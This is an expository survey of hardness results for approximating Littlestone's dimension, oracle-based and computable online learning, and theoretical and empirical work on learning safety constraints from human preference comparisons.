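Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in 2017 that, under randomised ETH, approximating Littlestone's dimension to within one particular factor slightly below 1 takes time n^((log n)^(1−o(1))). Brunner and colleagues don't discuss the dimension, but their rule applies well to this theorem. The result derived below combines the two papers and appears in neither.

The first step is to find the size of the table that the reduction produces from a formula of size s:

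1. The theorem of Moshkovitz and Raz turns the formula into a Label Cover puzzle with s^(1+o(1)) variables and as many constraints.
2. Manurangsi and Rubinstein divide the puzzle into r = s^(1/2+o(1)) blocks and make k = s^(o(1)) copies of each element.
3. The numbers of rows and columns are each at most 2^(rk) times 2^(O(E/r)), where E is the number of constraints. Both rk and E/r are s^(1/2+o(1)).

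The table therefore has size n = 2^(s^(1/2+o(1))), and log n is about √s. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the dimension closely enough would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(s^(1/2+o(1))). Ignoring constants and lower-order terms, the exponent for a formula of size one million would be around 1,000, compared with close to a million for the new algorithms.

SH rules out much more than polynomial time. If the measure K is log n, then b = 1/2, so the rule excludes time 2^((log n)^(2−ε)) = n^((log n)^(1−ε)) for every fixed ε > 0. This is almost the same as the original bound.

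The reduction is randomised and has a small chance of failing, so the argument needs randomised SH, which also covers algorithms that are right with probability at least 2/3. Brunner and colleagues extend their rule to randomised algorithms but state it only for deterministic reductions. A randomised reduction adds its own chance of error, but repeating the whole procedure and taking the majority answer can make that chance as small as necessary.

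The late October 2026 revision of Manurangsi's *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016) includes a similar calculation for the problem of finding the k nodes of a network with the most links among them. An older reduction to this problem also produces instances of size about 2^(√s). According to the revision, under Almost-ETH this reduction still rules out approximation to within a certain constant factor in time n^((log n)^(1−δ)) for every δ > 0.

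### Rougher estimates

Manurangsi's stronger result, which rules out polynomial-time approximation to within a factor of o(log n), is no longer supported by Gap-ETH. But the same reduction gives a nearly equal bound under randomised SH. That bound is also a derivation rather than a published theorem.

In that reduction, the table has size about 2^(N/√r), where r is adjustable, and the two cases to be distinguished differ by a factor of about N/r². Under Gap-ETH, r could grow arbitrarily slowly, but SH requires the exponent to fall by a factor that is a fixed power of N, so r must also grow like a power of N.

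Suppose r = N^0.02. Then √r = N^0.01, and log n is about N^0.99. The factor between the two cases is about N^0.96, or (log n)^0.97. The step from bicliques to Littlestone's dimension preserves at least a quarter of this factor, so a polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the dimension to within a factor of (log n)^0.96 could distinguish satisfiable formulas from those far from satisfiable in time 2^(O(N^0.99)). By Dinur's theorem, that would contradict randomised SH. Setting r to a smaller power of N brings the exponent of log n closer to 1. So under randomised SH, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the dimension to within a factor of (log n)^(1−ε), for any fixed ε > 0.

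Under randomised SH, an efficient algorithm could still improve on the trivial factor of log n by a factor such as log log n, but not by any fixed power of log n.

With r close to √N, the same reduction shows that approximation to within any constant factor takes more than n^((log n)^(1/3−ε)) time. The original bound under Gap-ETH had an exponent of o((log n)^(1/3)), so the new bound again loses only an arbitrarily small power of log n in the exponent.

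A sharper hypothesis would recover a little more of the hardness result. Brunner and colleagues describe a conjecture by Li that, for some constant c, no randomised algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms refute this for c below 1/2 but not for larger c. If it holds for at least one c, letting r be a large enough power of log N rules out approximation within a factor of log n/(log log n)^ξ for some constant ξ, the same form of bound that ETH used to give.

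### How secure is the replacement?

SH could also be refuted. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) lists several central hardness hypotheses, including the 3SUM Hypothesis, that algebraic algorithms refuted within weeks of each other, and it refutes the Hyperclique Hypothesis as well. *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* (Karthik and Minzer, 2026) reports that ChatGPT disproved a hypothesis that Karthik and three other theorists had proposed the same year for a clustering problem. An algorithm from 1995 was enough to refute it. Karthik and Minzer then proved nearly the same lower bounds under Almost-ETH. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (Bartlmae, 2026) likewise moved from Gap-ETH to the weaker conjecture when the refutations appeared just before the paper was finished. These papers show that theorists find SH useful,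 but they aren't evidence that it is true.

Faster algorithms for 3-SAT would undermine some hardness results for Littlestone's dimension sooner than others. If a randomised algorithm solved 3-SAT in time 2^(s^p) for some p below 1, the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis would be false, but one could still conjecture that no algorithm does better than some such p. The 2017 theorem would continue to rule out polynomial-time algorithms as long as the best possible p was above 1/2. At p = 0.8, for example, a sufficiently precise estimate would still take about n^((log n)^0.6) time. The 2022 reduction requires a larger p: it rules out polynomial-time approximation to within any constant factor if p is above 3/4, and to within a factor of about √(log n) if p is above 6/7.

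Dias and Lima prove that one version of OpenAI's method takes at least 2^(Ω(√N)) time on typical random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, where Ω(√N) means at least a constant times √N. They prove this in a model of running time based on the method's own steps. Speeding the method up to that limit would refute SH on those formulas, but nobody knows whether this is possible. The limit does not apply to other versions of the method.

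### The planted clique results

The new 3-SAT algorithms don't directly threaten the Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis, which concerns random networks. The usual formula for a clique problem has at least one variable per node. Even the new algorithms would take far longer to solve that formula than the N^(O(log N)) time that existing methods take, where N is now the number of nodes.

Faster algorithms for finding cliques are a more obvious danger. Fischer notes that a clique of k nodes can be detected in time about N^(ωk/3), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, and that OpenAI has lowered the bound on ω to 9/4. This gives N^(0.75k). The largest clique in a random network usually has about 2 log2 N nodes, so one can detect a planted clique by finding a slightly larger one, which takes time about N^(1.5 log2 N). The Strongish hypothesis doesn't specify the constant in front of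 log N, so a better constant doesn't refute it. Brunner and colleagues apply another recent clique algorithm to a related problem, where it also improves only the constant.

Fischer's own result concerns finding cliques in networks whose links each join three or more nodes. It too reduces the exponent only by a constant factor, and only for cliques of fixed size. But how the algorithm works weakens a common kind of evidence for hardness. In the smallest case, exhaustive search takes N^4 steps, and theorists had proved that two broad families of algebraic methods couldn't do better. Fischer's algorithm takes at most N^3.99999 steps because it does different parts of the calculation in different orders, which neither family allows. The evidence for the Strongish hypothesis also consists largely of proofs about particular families of algorithms.

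The best algorithms for planted cliques still behave as the hypothesis predicts. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives algorithms that find planted cliques of about 0.15√N nodes in time N^3.25 and cliques half that size in time N^4.20. Each halving therefore multiplies the time by roughly N. Going from √N to N^0.49 nodes takes 0.01 log2 N halvings, so if the pattern continued, the exponent would grow in proportion to log N. The paper appeared in September 2026, a month before the refutation of ETH, and reported no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques that grow more slowly than √N.

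The Strongish hypothesis has no known refutation, but it is the only one of the original assumptions that still supports the full o(log n) result.

The following table lists the main results for Littlestone's dimension of a class given as a full table. "Derived" marks bounds that follow from published reductions but that the papers don't state.

| Result | Original assumption | Present support |
|---|---|---|
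| No polynomial-time algorithm computes the dimension exactly | LogNP differs from P | Unchanged |
| Very precise estimates take n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) time | Randomised ETH | Randomised SH, for time n^((log n)^(1−ε)) (derived) |
| No polynomial-time algorithm comes within a factor of o(log n) | Gap-ETH, or Strongish Planted Clique | Strongish Planted Clique; randomised SH for the factor (log n)^(1−ε) (derived) |
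| No algorithm running in time n^(o((log n)^(1/3))) comes within a constant factor | Gap-ETH | Strongish Planted Clique; randomised SH for time n^((log n)^(1/3−ε)) (derived) |
| No polynomial-time algorithm comes within a constant factor | Planted Clique | Unchanged; also randomised SH (derived) |
| No algorithm running in time n^(o(log n)) comes within a constant factor | Strongish Planted Clique | Unchanged |

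## What does inapproximability mean for learning a concept class?

Manurangsi and Rubinstein conclude that no efficient learner can give in advance a guaranteed mistake bound close to the best possible one. Such a bound would be an estimate of Littlestone's dimension. It could not be below the dimension, because no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than that, and if it were always close to the best bound, it would be the kind of estimate that the hardness results rule out. Inapproximability doesn't show that an efficient learner will predict badly.

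It is easy to confuse three claims about a concept class:

- The best mistake bound is hard to compute.
- An optimal learner is slow to run.
- The class is hard to learn, so every efficient learner makes many mistakes.

When a concept class is given as a full table, there is good evidence that, at least for the worst tables, the best mistake bound is hard to compute and optimal learners are slow. This doesn't imply that the class is hard to learn.

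### Optimal learners and good learners

The Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA) is as hard to run as the dimension is to compute. Suppose a fast program could run SOA on any table. To test whether a class C has dimension greater than k, one could add a second group of 2^k concepts that label k new instances in every possible way, so that this group has dimension k. The concepts in each group label the other group's instances 0. The concepts from C label one more new instance, x, as 1, and the added concepts label it 0. If x comes first, SOA compares the dimensions of the two groups and predicts 1 exactly when C has dimension greater than k. Repeating this for each k up to log2 |C| would give the dimension of C.

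However, SOA is only one optimal learner. Manurangsi and Rubinstein point out that the hardness of computing the bound does not by itself rule out a fast learner that stays within the bound without computing it. Frances and Litman had concluded in 1998 that optimal learning is hard too, but Manurangsi and Rubinstein left open whether an efficient learner can be approximately optimal. Even a good approximation algorithm for the dimension might not yield such a learner, because SOA compares dimensions in every round. If the estimates don't distinguish a part of dimension 4 from a part of dimension 3, the learner may predict the wrong label and make a mistake that doesn't lower the dimension of its list.

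A learner can be good without being optimal. On a full table, the halving algorithm only has to count the labels in one row per round, and it makes at most log2 |C| mistakes. That is at most 9 for a class of 1,000 concepts and 29 for a class of a billion. If the larger class has a dimension much lower than 29, halving's guarantee is far from the best possible, but a limit of 29 mistakes over an unlimited number of rounds is still strong.

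Some classes are hard to learn because they require too much computation. When a class is too large for a table, the halving algorithm may take far too long. Manurangsi and Rubinstein cite a 1994 result by Avrim Blum that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, then some class can be learned in polynomial time from random examples but not in the online game. This difficulty comes from cryptography rather than from estimating the dimension, and a learner with unlimited computing time could still make few mistakes on the class.

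### The adversary's task is hard too

Littlestone's dimension describes a game against an adversary who always picks the most damaging instance. Manurangsi and Rubinstein note that this adversary's task is also intractable. A fast program that always chose the best next instance could be used to build an entire mistake tree of the greatest possible depth. The tree has at most |C| leaves, so this would take at most |C| − 1 calls, and its depth would be the dimension.

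They suggest that the mistake-bound model may therefore be too pessimistic. This is reasonable for a large class without obvious structure, where a real opponent may not find the worst sequence. For thresholds, however, the opponent's best strategy is to keep presenting the middle remaining instance, which is easy to do. Even an opponent who plays imperfectly may cause many mistakes.

### Learning from consistent concepts

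Another way around the hardness is to design learners that never compute the dimension. In 2023, Angelos Assos and colleagues proposed that the learner should get all its information about the class from a consistency oracle. The oracle receives labelled examples that at least one concept in the class fits, and returns one such concept.

The obvious method, predicting with the latest concept from the oracle, can make infinitely many mistakes even when the class has dimension 1. An example is the infinite class in which each concept gives one number the label 1 and all others the label 0. The oracle returns the concept for the number 1, the adversary presents 1, and the learner wrongly predicts the label 1. The oracle then returns the concept for the number 2, the adversary presents 2, and so on forever. A majority vote among three of these concepts would always predict 0 and so avoid these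 mistakes.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2024), in *Simple Online Learning with Consistent Oracle*, turn this idea into a general algorithm. It keeps a list of concepts from the oracle and works in levels:

1. At level 0, it predicts with the newest concept on the list until it makes a mistake. It then asks the oracle for a concept that fits all the examples on which it has made mistakes so far, and adds this concept to the list. It does this 16 times.
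2. At each higher level, it first runs the level below, which adds a group of concepts to the list. It then predicts by a majority vote of that group until the vote is wrong. After the mistake, it keeps half of the group, choosing only concepts that voted for the wrong label, and deletes the rest. It does all this 16 times.

The proof depends on keeping the concepts that were wrong. Suppose a group's vote was wrong on instance x. Every concept left in that group gives x the wrong label, while every concept the oracle returns later gives it the right one. So x separates the old group from all later groups. By the recursion for the dimension, if x separates two groups of dimension t, their union has dimension at least t + 1.

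The mistakes therefore make the dimension of the class formed by the listed concepts grow. Some of this growth is lost because each vote only guarantees a majority and the algorithm deletes half of each group. Kozachinskiy and Steifer show that each level still adds at least 1/2 to a lower bound on the dimension. If the algorithm completed level 2d − 1, the list would have dimension greater than d, which is impossible when all its concepts come from a class of dimension d. The algorithm must therefore stop making mistakes before it completes that level. Completing it would take 16 + 16² + ... + 16^(2d) mistakes, so the mistake bound is of order 256^d.

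The algorithm makes fewer than 272 mistakes for d = 1, fewer than 69,904 for d = 2, and fewer than 17.9 million for d = 3. Each prediction takes time proportional to the number of mistakes so far, and one version of the algorithm does not need d as an input. Assos and colleagues had also proved a bound of the form K^d, but Kozachinskiy and Steifer estimate that K in that proof is e^200,000, a number with more than 86,000 digits.

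For every learner in this model, the worst-case number of mistakes grows exponentially with the dimension d. In a simple version of the argument, the adversary contradicts every prediction for 2^(d+1) − 1 rounds and each time returns any concept that fits the labels so far. The returned concepts form a class of at most 2^(d+1) − 1 concepts, which has dimension at most d, so the model allows the adversary's choices. Kozachinskiy and Steifer choose the returned concepts more carefully and raise the lower bound to 3^d. For dimension 3, the adversary can force at least 27 mistakes, compared with 3 against a learner that knows the class. The best base for the exponential lies between 3 and 256.

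### Stronger oracles and advance notice

In *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) ask whether a stronger oracle would help. Their learner can randomise and can submit any finite set of labelled examples, including instances the adversary has not presented. The oracle returns a concept with the fewest errors on that set. They prove that the learner must still make on the order of 2^d mistakes in expectation, for any finite number of queries.

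Their adversary uses a class of thresholds on 2^d instances. A learner that knew the order of the instances could handle this class by binary search. The instances are points in a cube, and each lies in a thinner region than the last. The regions are placed at random, so a finite number of queries will almost certainly miss the regions that contain later instances. The oracle's answers therefore carry no information about future labels, and the learner is wrong half the time.

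Attias and colleagues also consider a weaker oracle that only answers yes or no when asked whether some concept fits a set of examples. It can replace the consistency oracle in the existing algorithms with the same mistake bounds, but the learner needs about T times as many calls over T rounds. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) uses the same yes/no queries to keep regret low when labels are noisy.

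A learner can avoid the exponential number of mistakes if it knows the T instances in advance. For a class of VC dimension v, about T^(v+1) yes/no queries are enough to find every labelling of those instances that the class allows. With this finite table of labellings, the learner can use an optimal strategy, though that strategy may be slow to compute.

A learner needs far fewer queries to the consistency oracle to learn thresholds on an unknown order if it randomises. It picks two instances at random from those whose labels are still uncertain, and asks for a concept that labels one of them 0 and the other 1. With a fixed positive probability, this concept gives each label to at least a third of the uncertain instances. The learner predicts with such a concept until it makes a mistake, which settles the labels of at least a third of the uncertain instances. About log T queries and log T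 mistakes are therefore enough. The deterministic method of Attias and colleagues needs about T queries. *An Exponential Deterministic--Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (2026) establishes an exponential gap between deterministic and randomised learners for this problem.

### What the oracle itself costs

A program can implement the consistency oracle in polynomial time on a full table by searching the columns for one that fits the examples. Kozachinskiy and Steifer's learner therefore also runs in polynomial time on a table. But in practice, halving always has a better guarantee there. Even for dimension 1, the oracle learner's bound of 271 mistakes is lower than halving's bound of log2 |C| only if the class has more than 2^271 concepts, and nobody could write down a table that large.

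The oracle learner is useful for classes that are infinite or too large to list, because its mistake bound doesn't depend on the number of concepts. But for these classes, the oracle's answers can be hard to compute. Suppose a circuit takes an instance and a concept as inputs and computes the label. Finding a concept that labels a given instance 1 then means finding a concept input that makes the circuit output 1, which is a form of satisfiability and NP-hard in general. So the learner avoids computing the dimension but may have to solve another hard problem. It is worth using for classes in which it is easy to find a concept that fits the data.

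### Classes that no program can learn

For infinite classes, a learner may be impossible to program. Littlestone's theorem guarantees that a strategy exists, but a strategy is a function from past examples to predictions, and some functions are not computable. In *On Computable Online Learning*, Hasrati and Ben-David (2023) studied online learning when the learner has to be a program.

In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues presented a class based on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. No program can answer this correctly in every case. The programs are numbered 0, 1, 2, and so on, and the class contains one concept for each. The concept for program *e* labels the numbers 2*e* and 2*e* + 1 with 1 if the program stops when given its own number as input, and labels only 2*e* with 1 if it doesn't. All other labels are 0.

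This class has dimension 1, because each number has the label 1 in at most one concept. An optimal learner must predict 0 for 2*e* at the start, so if the label is 1, it has made its only allowed mistake. It must then label 2*e* + 1 correctly, which would solve the halting problem, so no program can be an optimal learner for this class. But a program that always predicts 0, except on numbers it has already seen with the label 1, makes at most two mistakes, only one more than an optimal learner.

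Hasrati and Ben-David constructed a class of dimension 1 for which no program has a finite mistake bound. In slightly simplified form, the construction reserves a separate run of M numbers for each learning program and each length M. One concept contradicts that program's prediction on every number in the run and labels all other numbers 0. So for every M, each program makes at least M mistakes on some concept. The dimension is still 1, because each number has the label 1 in at most one concept. A learner not limited to what programs can compute would know the correct concept after its first mistake. But a program would have to work out that concept's other labels by simulating the program the concept contradicts, and the simulation might never stop.

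Although each concept in this class is computable, no program can list them all. Hasrati and Ben-David left open whether a class that a program can list could be just as unlearnable. Kozachinskiy and Steifer's algorithm rules this out when the dimension d is finite. A program can implement the consistency oracle by searching the list until it finds a concept that fits the examples. In the realizable setting this search always ends, so the learner is computable and has a mistake bound of order 256^d.

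### Effective Littlestone dimension

*Effective Littlestone Dimension* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2024) introduces a modified dimension intended to capture computable learning. A class has ordinary dimension at most d if every mistake tree of depth d + 1 has a path that no concept fits. The effective dimension is the smallest d for which a program can find such a path in any tree of depth d + 1.

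Computable learning requires a finite effective dimension if the learner must answer on every input, including examples that no concept fits. To find a path that no concept fits, one can run a learner with mistake bound d on a tree of depth d + 1 and always take the branch that contradicts its prediction. The learner then makes d + 1 mistakes, which its bound rules out for any path that a concept fits.

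However, a finite effective dimension does not guarantee that some program has a finite mistake bound. Delle Rose and colleagues constructed a class of effective dimension 2 for which no program has one. They define the class by a list of restrictions that grows while a learning program computes its prediction. Until the program answers, the restrictions only force more numbers to have the same label as the current one. If it answers, the next restriction fixes the opposite label and the process moves on to a new number. The program therefore either makes a mistake every time or never answers for some number. Each learning program has its own infinite set of numbers, and no concept assigns the label 1 to numbers in more than one of these sets, which keeps the dimension at 2.

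The effective dimension d equals the best computable mistake bound if the learner knows in advance an upper limit N on the numbers it will see. The learner can then find an impossible path in each of the finitely many trees that use numbers up to N, and rule out every labelling that fits one of those paths. The remaining labellings form a finite table of dimension at most d, on which the learner can run SOA. The size of N affects the computing time but not the mistake bound. Classes of effective dimension 1 have a computable learner that makes at most one mistake even without such a limit.

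### Worst cases and particular classes

The hardness results concern only the worst tables, so some classes can still have simple formulas for the dimension, such as the one Daga and Ramu found for intervals. For intervals on a million points, a full table would have a million rows and about 500 billion columns, but a few arithmetic operations with the formula give 38 as the dimension, and therefore as the best mistake bound. Daga and Ramu also describe an optimal learner that needs only about log m steps per round on m points.

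The structure of intervals makes this possible. The learner can group neighbouring points into pairs, learn the label of one point in each pair, and copy it to the other. A copied label can be wrong only if an end of the interval falls inside the pair. Doubling the number of points therefore adds at most two mistakes, one for each end. For all but the smallest sizes, the adversary can force two more mistakes by inserting a new point between every two neighbours, because the new point at each end of the interval can have either label. An arbitrary table has no such relation between a large class and a smaller one.

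A class can also be easy to learn even if nobody knows its exact dimension. Boxes are an example. Daga and Ramu cite an efficient learner by Chen and Maass for boxes defined by *a* numerical attributes with n possible values each. After its first positive example, the learner searches for each side of the box separately and tolerates some errors. It makes at most on the order of *a*² log n mistakes, while the best possible learner makes on the order of *a* log n.

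Inapproximability is a property of an infinite family of tables, so it cannot apply to a single finite class. The eight severity rules have dimension 3, and a program that prints "3" is a fast and correct algorithm for that class. Such a program exists for every finite class, even if nobody knows which number it should print. The known hardness proofs use tables that encode logical formulas or networks. To show that the dimension is hard to estimate for some other family, one would have to show that the family contains tables like these, or give a new reduction.

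## When can safe behaviour be learned from preferences with a guarantee?

A guarantee is possible if people judge answers by a standard that belongs to a known class. If an adversary may choose the comparisons, the class also needs a finite Littlestone dimension. If prompts and answers are random, a finite alignment dimension is enough, which is a weaker condition. Current systems that infer safety limits from comparisons don't meet these conditions, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

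### Preferences as labels

A reward function r assigns a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. It therefore labels every triple of a prompt and two answers with 0 if the first answer scores higher and 1 if the second does. A set of candidate reward functions defines a concept class whose instances are these triples, and a person who compares two answers reveals one label.

For example, suppose a prompt has five possible answers, numbered by how much detail they give, from 1 (a bare refusal) to 5 (full instructions). Each candidate reward function has an ideal level of detail p and gives answer y the score −|y − p|, so answers closer to p score higher. The eight candidates for p are 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and so on up to 4.75.

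The less detailed of two answers is better exactly when p lies below their midpoint. The ten pairs of answers have seven different midpoints, from 1.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5, and each divides the eight ideals, in order, at a different place. This is the same structure as the seven requests and eight severity rules, so Littlestone's dimension is again 3. The adversary starts with answers 1 and 5, whose midpoint of 3 splits the ideals into two groups of four, and then keeps halving the remaining ideals as before.

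If a person's choices follow one of these eight reward functions, SOA predicts at most three choices wrongly, over any number of comparisons in any order. This holds only if the learner sees the person's choice after each prediction. The bound applies to wrong predictions about pairs, not to harmful answers. A model that relies on a wrong prediction could still give full instructions where the person wanted a refusal.

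The bound grows quickly if the class assumes less. Suppose the person may rank the five answers in any order. There are 120 rankings, so the dimension is at most log2 120 rounded down, or 6. An adversary can reach 6 by sorting the answers into place one at a time, as in binary search: placing the second and third answers costs the learner one mistake each, and placing the fourth and fifth costs two each. With many prompts, it matters most whether the same standard applies to all of them:

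| What the class assumes | Littlestone's dimension for 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| One ideal level of detail for all prompts | 3 |
| One ranking of the five answers for all prompts | 6 |
| A separate ideal level for each prompt | 300 |
| A separate ranking for each prompt | 600 |

In the last two rows, the comparisons for one prompt carry no information about the next one. A small bound therefore requires an assumption that links the prompts, and the guarantee fails if that assumption is wrong.

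### The alignment dimension

Developers can also leave a language model's weights unchanged and choose among several answers that it generates, which researchers call inference-time alignment. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a learner can make this choice well using only labelled data. Their reward functions give every answer a score of 1 (acceptable) or 0 (unacceptable), and the true reward function belongs to a known class R. The task has two stages:

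1. In training, the learner receives m random prompts. For each prompt, the model generates a slate of k answers, and the learner finds out which of them are acceptable.
2. In the test, the learner receives a new prompt from the same distribution and a new slate of k answers, and has to pick an acceptable one.

The model's answer to almost any prompt must already be acceptable with probability at least γ. If γ is 0.2, for example, the chance that a slate of 19 answers contains no acceptable one is less than 2.5 per cent.

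R is alignment learnable if, for all γ, ε and δ between 0 and 1, every large enough slate size k has a finite m such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training produces a learner whose pick is unacceptable at most a fraction ε of the time. The same k and m must work for every true reward function in R, every distribution of prompts and every model that satisfies the condition on γ.

The alignment dimension is defined using triples of a prompt and two answers. R alignment-shatters a set of d triples if, for each of the 2^d ways of choosing one answer from each triple, some reward function in R accepts the chosen answers and rejects the others. Several triples may share a prompt. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest set that R alignment-shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Hanneke and colleagues prove that R is alignment learnable exactly when its alignment dimension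 is finite.

The alignment dimension can be small even when the reward function itself can't be learned. Suppose there are infinitely many prompts, each with a cautious answer that every reward function accepts and a detailed answer whose acceptability varies independently from prompt to prompt. Because of this independence, the class has infinite VC dimension, and the training data give no information about the detailed answer to a new prompt. But its alignment dimension is 0, because every reward function accepts the cautious answers. The learner picks the cautious answer if it is on the slate. If it isn't, the detailed answer is almost certainly acceptable, because a large slate rarely contains no acceptable answer.

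A common method is to fit a reward function to the data and pick the answer with the highest score. This can fail on the same class, because the fitted function may accept both answers to a new prompt, making the choice between them random. In another of the paper's examples, answers run from mild to severe and each prompt has its own unknown cut-off. Picking the mildest answer on the slate works. But if the slate contains only the two answers on either side of the cut-off, a yes/no reward function fixed in advance separates them for at most half of possible cut-offs. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a reward with more than two values would avoid the problem.

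Caution isn't always enough either. The paper also gives a class with alignment dimension 1 in which, for any new prompt, each of the two answers is unacceptable under some reward function that fits the training data.

### Why finiteness is the right condition

To show that a finite dimension is enough, Hanneke and colleagues train a predictor on pairs of answers. They take one random pair from each training slate and keep it only if exactly one of the two answers is acceptable. For a new slate, the predictor picks a winner from every pair of answers, and the learner returns an answer with the most wins.

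Suppose the slate has at least one acceptable answer and B unacceptable ones, and the predictor is right about every pair that contains one of each. Each acceptable answer then beats all B unacceptable ones, so it has at least B points. An unacceptable answer can only beat other unacceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1. The answer with the most points is therefore acceptable, whatever the predictor chooses between two acceptable or two unacceptable answers.

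The method needs a very accurate predictor, because one error in a mixed pair can change the result. A slate of 19 answers has 171 pairs, and for a total error of 5 per cent the proof allows an error of only about 0.015 per cent per pair. The number of training prompts is of order k²(d + log(1/δ))/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the alignment dimension.

For the converse, suppose R alignment-shatters d triples, with d at least 4mk². Hanneke and colleagues flip a coin for each triple to decide which of its two answers is acceptable. Shattering ensures that some reward function in R fits all the flips. The model generates an answer by choosing a triple at random and then one of its two answers at random, so half of the model's answers are acceptable.

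The training slates contain mk answers in total, so they reveal at most mk of the d coin flips. The chance that a test slate of k answers includes one from a revealed pair is at most mk²/d, which is at most 1/4. If it includes none, the learner has no information about any answer on the slate, and its pick is unacceptable with probability 1/2. Its average error is therefore at least 3/8. So for some reward function in R, the error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 2/7.

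With 1,000 training prompts and slates of 10 answers, 400,000 shattered triples are enough for this argument. A class with infinite alignment dimension shatters sets of every size, so no finite amount of training data is enough.

### Random prompts and adversaries

The alignment dimension is the VC dimension of the class of comparisons that R produces. This class is partial, because a triple has no label if both answers have the same score. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) recounts that the criteria for learning ordinary classes also apply to partial ones. The criterion is a finite VC dimension for learning from random data and a finite Littlestone dimension for learning against an adversary.

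Requiring a finite alignment dimension is a weaker condition than requiring a finite Littlestone dimension. The alignment dimension, like any VC dimension, can't exceed Littlestone's dimension for the same comparisons, and it can be finite when Littlestone's is infinite. For example, suppose each reward function has a severity cut-off, and accepts only a refusal for prompts at or above it and only a helpful answer for prompts below it. As with the severity rules, the alignment dimension is 1, but Littlestone's dimension is infinite if severity scores have unlimited precision.

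*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies an adversarial game in which the learner must produce an acceptable answer itself. After each answer, the learner sees either one acceptable answer, one acceptable answer and whether its own was acceptable, or the full set of acceptable answers. Each kind of feedback has its own version of Littlestone's dimension, which equals the best mistake bound when some rule in the class is always right. For a finite class, none of these dimensions exceeds log2 of the number of rules.

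When no rule in the class is right in every round, a finite dimension d may no longer keep regret low, where regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best rule. With ordinary labels, regret over T rounds can still be kept to order √(dT). Pour and colleagues give a class with one prompt, three possible answers and three rules, each accepting a different pair of answers. Its dimension is 1. But if the learner sees only one acceptable answer per round, an adversary can force a regret of at least T/9, or 100 extra mistakes in 900 rounds. The adversary picks the answers it shows at random, so the learner can't tell that the answer it favours is often unacceptable. If the learner sees all the acceptable answers each round, it can keep its expected regret on this class below 1.6, however large T is.

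Regret again grows more slowly than T when the learner sees one acceptable answer and finds out whether its own answer was acceptable. But the bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible answers, which makes it useless for texts of more than a few words.

### Inferring a cost limit

In practice, researchers train neural networks on comparisons without computing any dimension. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) trains agents to maximize reward while keeping their average cost, such as the number of collisions per run, below a limit. The agent isn't given the costs or the limit, so it has to infer them from comparisons between pairs of runs and from a "safe" or "unsafe" label on each run.

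The usual approach is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one run to another depends on the difference between their scores. Li and colleagues argue that it can rank runs correctly and still underestimate the average cost. One collision often leads to more, so a few runs have very high costs. For example, if nine runs cost 0 and one costs 100, the average is 10. A model that gives the bad run a cost of 20 ranks all ten correctly but puts the average at 2, so the runs would wrongly appear to meet a limit of 5.

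Their method changes the training in three ways. It pushes the learned costs of unsafe runs well above the limit instead of just past it, leaving what they call a dead zone. It favours learned costs that are spread out, because nearly equal costs give the agent little guidance. It uses 18,000 comparison queries before the agent starts training and 2,000 more during training.

The table shows the average true cost in three simulated navigation tasks, with the reward in brackets. One agent had access to the true costs.

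| Task (cost limit) | True costs known | Standard Bradley–Terry | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.70 (23.50) | 26.97 (24.26) | 18.50 (23.41) |
| Push (35) | 36.17 (4.77) | 41.85 (4.09) | 34.86 (3.20) |
| Button (40) | 38.25 (8.96) | 50.78 (9.01) | 37.51 (8.73) |

The new method also kept the average cost below the limit in three tasks with walking and running robots, while the standard model exceeded it in five of all six tasks. These averages are over five training runs, and on Button the standard deviation was 5.65, so some of the trained agents may well have exceeded the limit.

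On Button, the standard model's learned costs were more accurate, at 82 per cent against 80, but its agent exceeded the limit by more than 10. Both Littlestone's dimension and the alignment dimension concern how often a learner mislabels a comparison. When safety depends on an average cost, a learner with fewer wrong labels can still produce a more dangerous agent.

The experiments also show why it matters that test data come from the same distribution as training data. As the agent learns, its behaviour changes, and so do the runs that the cost model evaluates. Without the 2,000 later queries, the average cost on Goal was 22.70, above the limit of 20. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, but only for the learned limit, which may differ from the true one.

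In the simulations, a program with access to the true costs answered all the queries. Only a preliminary test on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, used human judgements. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the method had a win rate of 82.1 per cent for harmlessness, compared with 76.5 per cent for an earlier method, Safe RLHF.

### Safety rules shared by a crowd

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) considers users who want different things but agree on what is unsafe. Each user's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step. Let L be the number of steps in a run. If K is more than 2L times the largest personal reward per step, every user prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. A single reward model trained on unlimited data will then rank all safe runs above all unsafe ones.

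That reward model also learns the users' personal goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model ranks all runs exactly as that group does. The required share depends on the runs but is always at least half. Adding such a model to the reward for a new task pulls the agent towards the majority's goals.

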